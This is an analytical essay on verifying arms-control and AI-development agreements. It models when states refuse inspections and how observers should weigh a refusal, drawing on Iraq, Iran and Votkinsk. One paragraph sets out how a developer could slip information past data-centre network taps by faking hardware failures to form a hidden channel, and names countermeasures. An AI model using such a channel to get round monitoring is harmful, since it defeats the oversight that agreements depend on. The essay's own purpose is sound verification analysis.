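The term in square brackets is what the host could expect if it shut the inspectors out and then tried to arm. It contains k/δ rather than k because the host pays for the attempt one period before the other amounts count. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it. If the amounts the two states could get by breaking the deal add up to more than the total, no division of the total will satisfy both.

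Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, so the total is 10, and that the host could expect 4.1 from shutting the inspectors out. The deal is then safe only while conflict is worth 5.9 or less to the inspecting state. Suppose also that deterring the host from cheating takes an openness of 0.6.

| Openness | Conflict is worth, to the inspecting state | Sum with the host's 4.1 | The same after a redesign | Sum with the host's 4.1 |
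|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

With the original inspections, the host can safely allow an openness of at most 0.4, but inspectors need 0.6, so there is no deal, even though both states would be better off with one. The redesigned inspections reveal less militarily useful information at each level of openness. This raises the host's safe limit to 0.7, so any level from 0.6 to 0.7 works. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk made this kind of difference. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if inspectors were not certain to catch a cheat.

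Negotiators can also lower the 0.6. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons matter less when states are already allowed a hundred. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban without inspectors, but it would have cost the civilian economy a great deal. Switching off AI chips would similarly make an agreement easier to check at the civilian economy's expense.

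In a version of the model where both states can arm, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal. An AI agreement would therefore have to be safe for both American and Chinese developers, not just those in whichever country was ahead.

The model explains why a deal fails better than it explains how outsiders misjudge a refusal. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know everything except whether the host is arming, including how much the inspectors' knowledge would be worth in a conflict. An inspecting state that knew this would understand why the host refused inspections. But Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Washington was largely unaware of how much inspections endangered Saddam.

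Coe and Vaynman also assume that the inspecting state rewards compliance and never mistakes it for cheating. They acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a compliant host might be punished anyway. A host that expects no reward has little reason to accept even a safe inspection, and Iraq had reason to expect the sanctions to continue whatever it did. This weakens their claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection.

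### What a refusal adds to suspicion

How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how often compliant states refuse too. In another invented example, 20 of 100 states under inspection are violating the agreement and 80 are complying. Of the violators, 90 per cent refuse inspectors. So do 60 per cent of the compliant states, because the inspections would expose their secrets. A safer inspection cuts the compliant states' refusal rate to 5 per cent.

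| | Violators who refuse | Compliant states that refuse | Chance that a state that refuses is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 18 in 66, or 27% |
| Safer inspection | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 18 in 22, or 82% |

A refusal raises the chance that a state is in violation from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent under the ordinary inspection, but to 82 per cent under the safer one. In addition, 44 compliant states that would have refused the ordinary inspection accept the safer one and can therefore show that they are complying.

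An observer who overlooks the fear of spies will assume that hardly any innocent state would refuse inspection. He will then use the wrong row of the table and put the chance of guilt at 82 per cent instead of 27. American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer thought a violation was before the refusal. If he thought it 60 per cent likely, a refusal of the ordinary inspection raises that to 69 per cent, and a refusal of the safer one raises it to 96. Iraq's record of lying gave analysts a reason to start with a high estimate. The CIA's reviewers, in passages reprinted by Time, warned that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, this becomes "a heavy factor" in an analyst's calculations. A high starting estimate can be reasonable, but an analyst who has based it on the old lies should not count them again when he interprets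 the refusal.

He also should not count every refusal as new evidence. If he treated eight refusals of the ordinary inspection as independent, his estimate of the chance of guilt would rise from 20 per cent to more than 86. But a ruler who closes one palace to protect his bodyguards will probably close the other seven for the same reason, so the later refusals add very little evidence.

Nobody knows the real percentages for any of these cases, but observers can still ask which features are more common in refusals by compliant states than in refusals by violators, and how easily a violator could imitate them.

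### Does the refusal match where the secrets lie?

A state that fears spies can be expected to refuse access where spies would learn most and tolerate it elsewhere. Iraq accepted cameras in its weapons plants but obstructed visits to Saddam's guards. Between the two wars, Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged nuclear plants but kept them out of the bombed ones. An AI developer with the same fear might let inspectors count its chips but refuse to show them its training code.

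A cheat can pass this test by putting the forbidden work next to a genuine secret, such as by running a banned training project in a classified military data centre. The test is therefore more useful when a state fails it. If a host refuses to let anyone measure the power supply of a data centre whose size and location are already public, fear of espionage is a poor explanation.

### Does the state offer other proof?

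A compliant state has a reason to look for other ways to show its compliance. Brazil covered its centrifuges but offered measurements of the uranium going in and out. The Soviet Union moved its missiles into the open so that American satellites could see them. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START, as Scher notes, have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's monitoring from outside. A host that bars inspectors and then starts hiding its sites from satellites is harder to believe.

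The offer has to be relevant to what inspectors are trying to find out. A cheat can supply plenty of genuine evidence about something else, such as complete records for its declared chips when the forbidden work is on hidden ones. It can also clear a building before offering a tour. Iraq's presidential sites were already empty when inspectors toured them.

Some innocent states have no other proof to offer. Iraq had destroyed its records, and Iran may be unable to show how much uranium the bombing buried.

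Scher considers whistleblower channels minimally invasive, but a host might still fear that they would expose its secrets. He cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families. If a rival state paid the rewards, the scheme would look to the host much like the American reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme. A host would have less to fear if an international body paid only for evidence of violations and refused all other information. Even then, a state could advertise the channel and quietly threaten anyone who used it.

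### Did the objection come before the suspicion?

An objection is more believable if the state raised it before anyone accused it of cheating. British officials worried about their empty stocks while the great powers were still discussing whether to have inspections. Iran's objection to information from secret services is less believable because Iran made it after the IAEA had asked to visit two undeclared sites.

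A patient cheat could complain about spies while negotiating the treaty and win an exemption for the site where it planned to cheat. An honest state may have no reason to complain until later. Iran could not have objected to the American reward before the United States offered it. Observers should therefore compare the date of the objection with the dates of both the accusation and whatever caused the fear.

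A host could make such comparisons easier by registering its sensitive sites when an agreement begins. For AI research, Scher proposes that developers register their plans with inspectors in advance. If a forbidden project were then found, either the inspectors had misclassified it or the developer had evaded registration, so there would be fewer innocent explanations. But a full description of a project would reveal its methods. A developer worried about a rival could instead register a hash of the plan and reveal the plan only if a dispute arose.

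### Does the state accept a safer inspection?

This test is harder for a cheat to pass than the others, because a cheat that accepts the inspection may be caught. The dispute over the scanner at Votkinsk shows what an honest objection can look like. Soviet officials named the features they disliked and let the scanner operate once experts had changed the procedures.

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years, although the Security Council had loosened the inspectors' ties to governments. When Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, it demanded, according to the Heritage Foundation, that the rules on eliminating its weapons also apply to Israel. That condition would not have kept spies out of Iraq. Iran's demand that the IAEA condemn the attacks on its plants would not keep spies out either. Such conditions suggest that a state is bargaining, but a compliant state may bargain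 as readily as one that is cheating.

A cheat may accept an inspection with less risk of espionage because violations are also easier to hide from it. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, warned before the Iraq war that softer procedures could create a false sense of security. It pointed out that IAEA inspections before 1990 had missed Iraq's multibillion-dollar nuclear programme.

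Suppose, in the invented example, that the safer inspection is so weak that only 45 per cent of violators refuse it. The probability that a refusing state is a violator is then 69 per cent instead of 82. Acceptance also becomes less reassuring. Before the inspectors have looked at anything, 11 of the 87 states that accept are violators (about 13 per cent), compared with 2 of the 34 that accept the ordinary inspection (about 6 per cent).

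A developer could accept the network taps proposed for AI data centres and still sneak information past them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The developer could fake such failures and choose the word at which each answer breaks off, which would send out about 13 bits each time. At that rate, it would take more than six months to send a ten-page account of a forbidden experiment, but a short result could be sent in a day. Inspectors could look for suspicious failure rates, or have the gateway add fake failures to obscure the message.

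A cheat can also agree in principle to a safer inspection and then keep asking for one more change. A deadline helps if it leaves the host time to examine the equipment. Inspectors can also ask the host to state beforehand which changes would be enough, as the experts at Votkinsk in effect did.

### A compliant state may not trust the safer design

The 82 per cent figure depends on compliant states believing that the new inspection is safe. If 30 per cent of them still refused, 24 compliant states would refuse alongside the 18 guilty ones, and the chance that a refusal hid a violation would be only 43 per cent. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, even if engineers have raised the safe level of openness to 0.7, a host that still believes it is 0.4 will refuse.

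A government can reasonably fear that inspection equipment will be used to spy on it. Iraq had accepted UNSCOM's camera relays as monitoring equipment, and they reportedly contained antennas. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of ways to check computer chips for sabotage, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Their own design avoids that problem, but they say it still needs practical trials and attempts by security specialists to break it. Until then, a government could refuse it even if it had nothing to hide.

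Comparisons of verification methods can leave out this distrust. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether proposals are technically feasible, and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. A method may do well in such a comparison even if no government would allow it in its data centres.

The best way to tell a protective refusal from a guilty one is to let the host help design the inspection and choose equipment at random to take apart. If the host then refuses without naming a defect or suggesting an alternative, the refusal is stronger evidence of guilt. A host may keep quiet about a weakness it knows of, for example because its own spies use the same technique, but it could still propose a different method.

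### A state can be afraid and guilty

Proof that a state fears spies does not show that it is keeping the rules. Suppose that violators are as likely as compliant states to have this fear, and that the fear alone is enough to make either refuse. Then learning that a refusing state is afraid removes only the suspicion that its refusal added, and the chance of a violation falls back from 27 per cent to the original 20.

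In Coe and Vaynman's model, when there is no deal, the host arms, and it keeps inspectors out because they would learn things that would help an attacker. It isn't trying to conceal that it is arming, since the other side already expects it to. Iraq in the early 1990s had forbidden programmes to hide, but it may also have feared that what inspectors learned would help an attacker.

Tests of sincerity can show that a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looked, and that a different inspection might be worth offering, but they cannot replace an inspection.

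### A sincere fear may not excuse a breach

Iraq's refusals were breaches even when its fear was sincere. Resolution 687 placed the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains, and Iraq's fear for Saddam's safety did not shift that burden to the inspectors. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution under the chapter of the UN Charter that permits military force.

A practical argument for this strictness is that if a sincere fear were enough to excuse a refusal, every state would claim one, and other states would have no assurance about any of them. Before refusing entry, a host with a real fear can usually ask for different inspectors, propose managed access or complain to the body that supervises the agreement.

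The inspecting state has obligations too. Using inspections to spy gives the host a real grievance and makes the next refusal harder to interpret. If the inspecting state also rejects a safer inspection that would answer the question equally well, it bears part of the blame for the refusal.

The reason for a breach should also affect the response. In the invented example, a government that attacked every state refusing the ordinary inspection would attack 48 compliant states to reach 18 violators. Even if all 66 had broken their agreements, it would make sense to offer them the safer inspection first.
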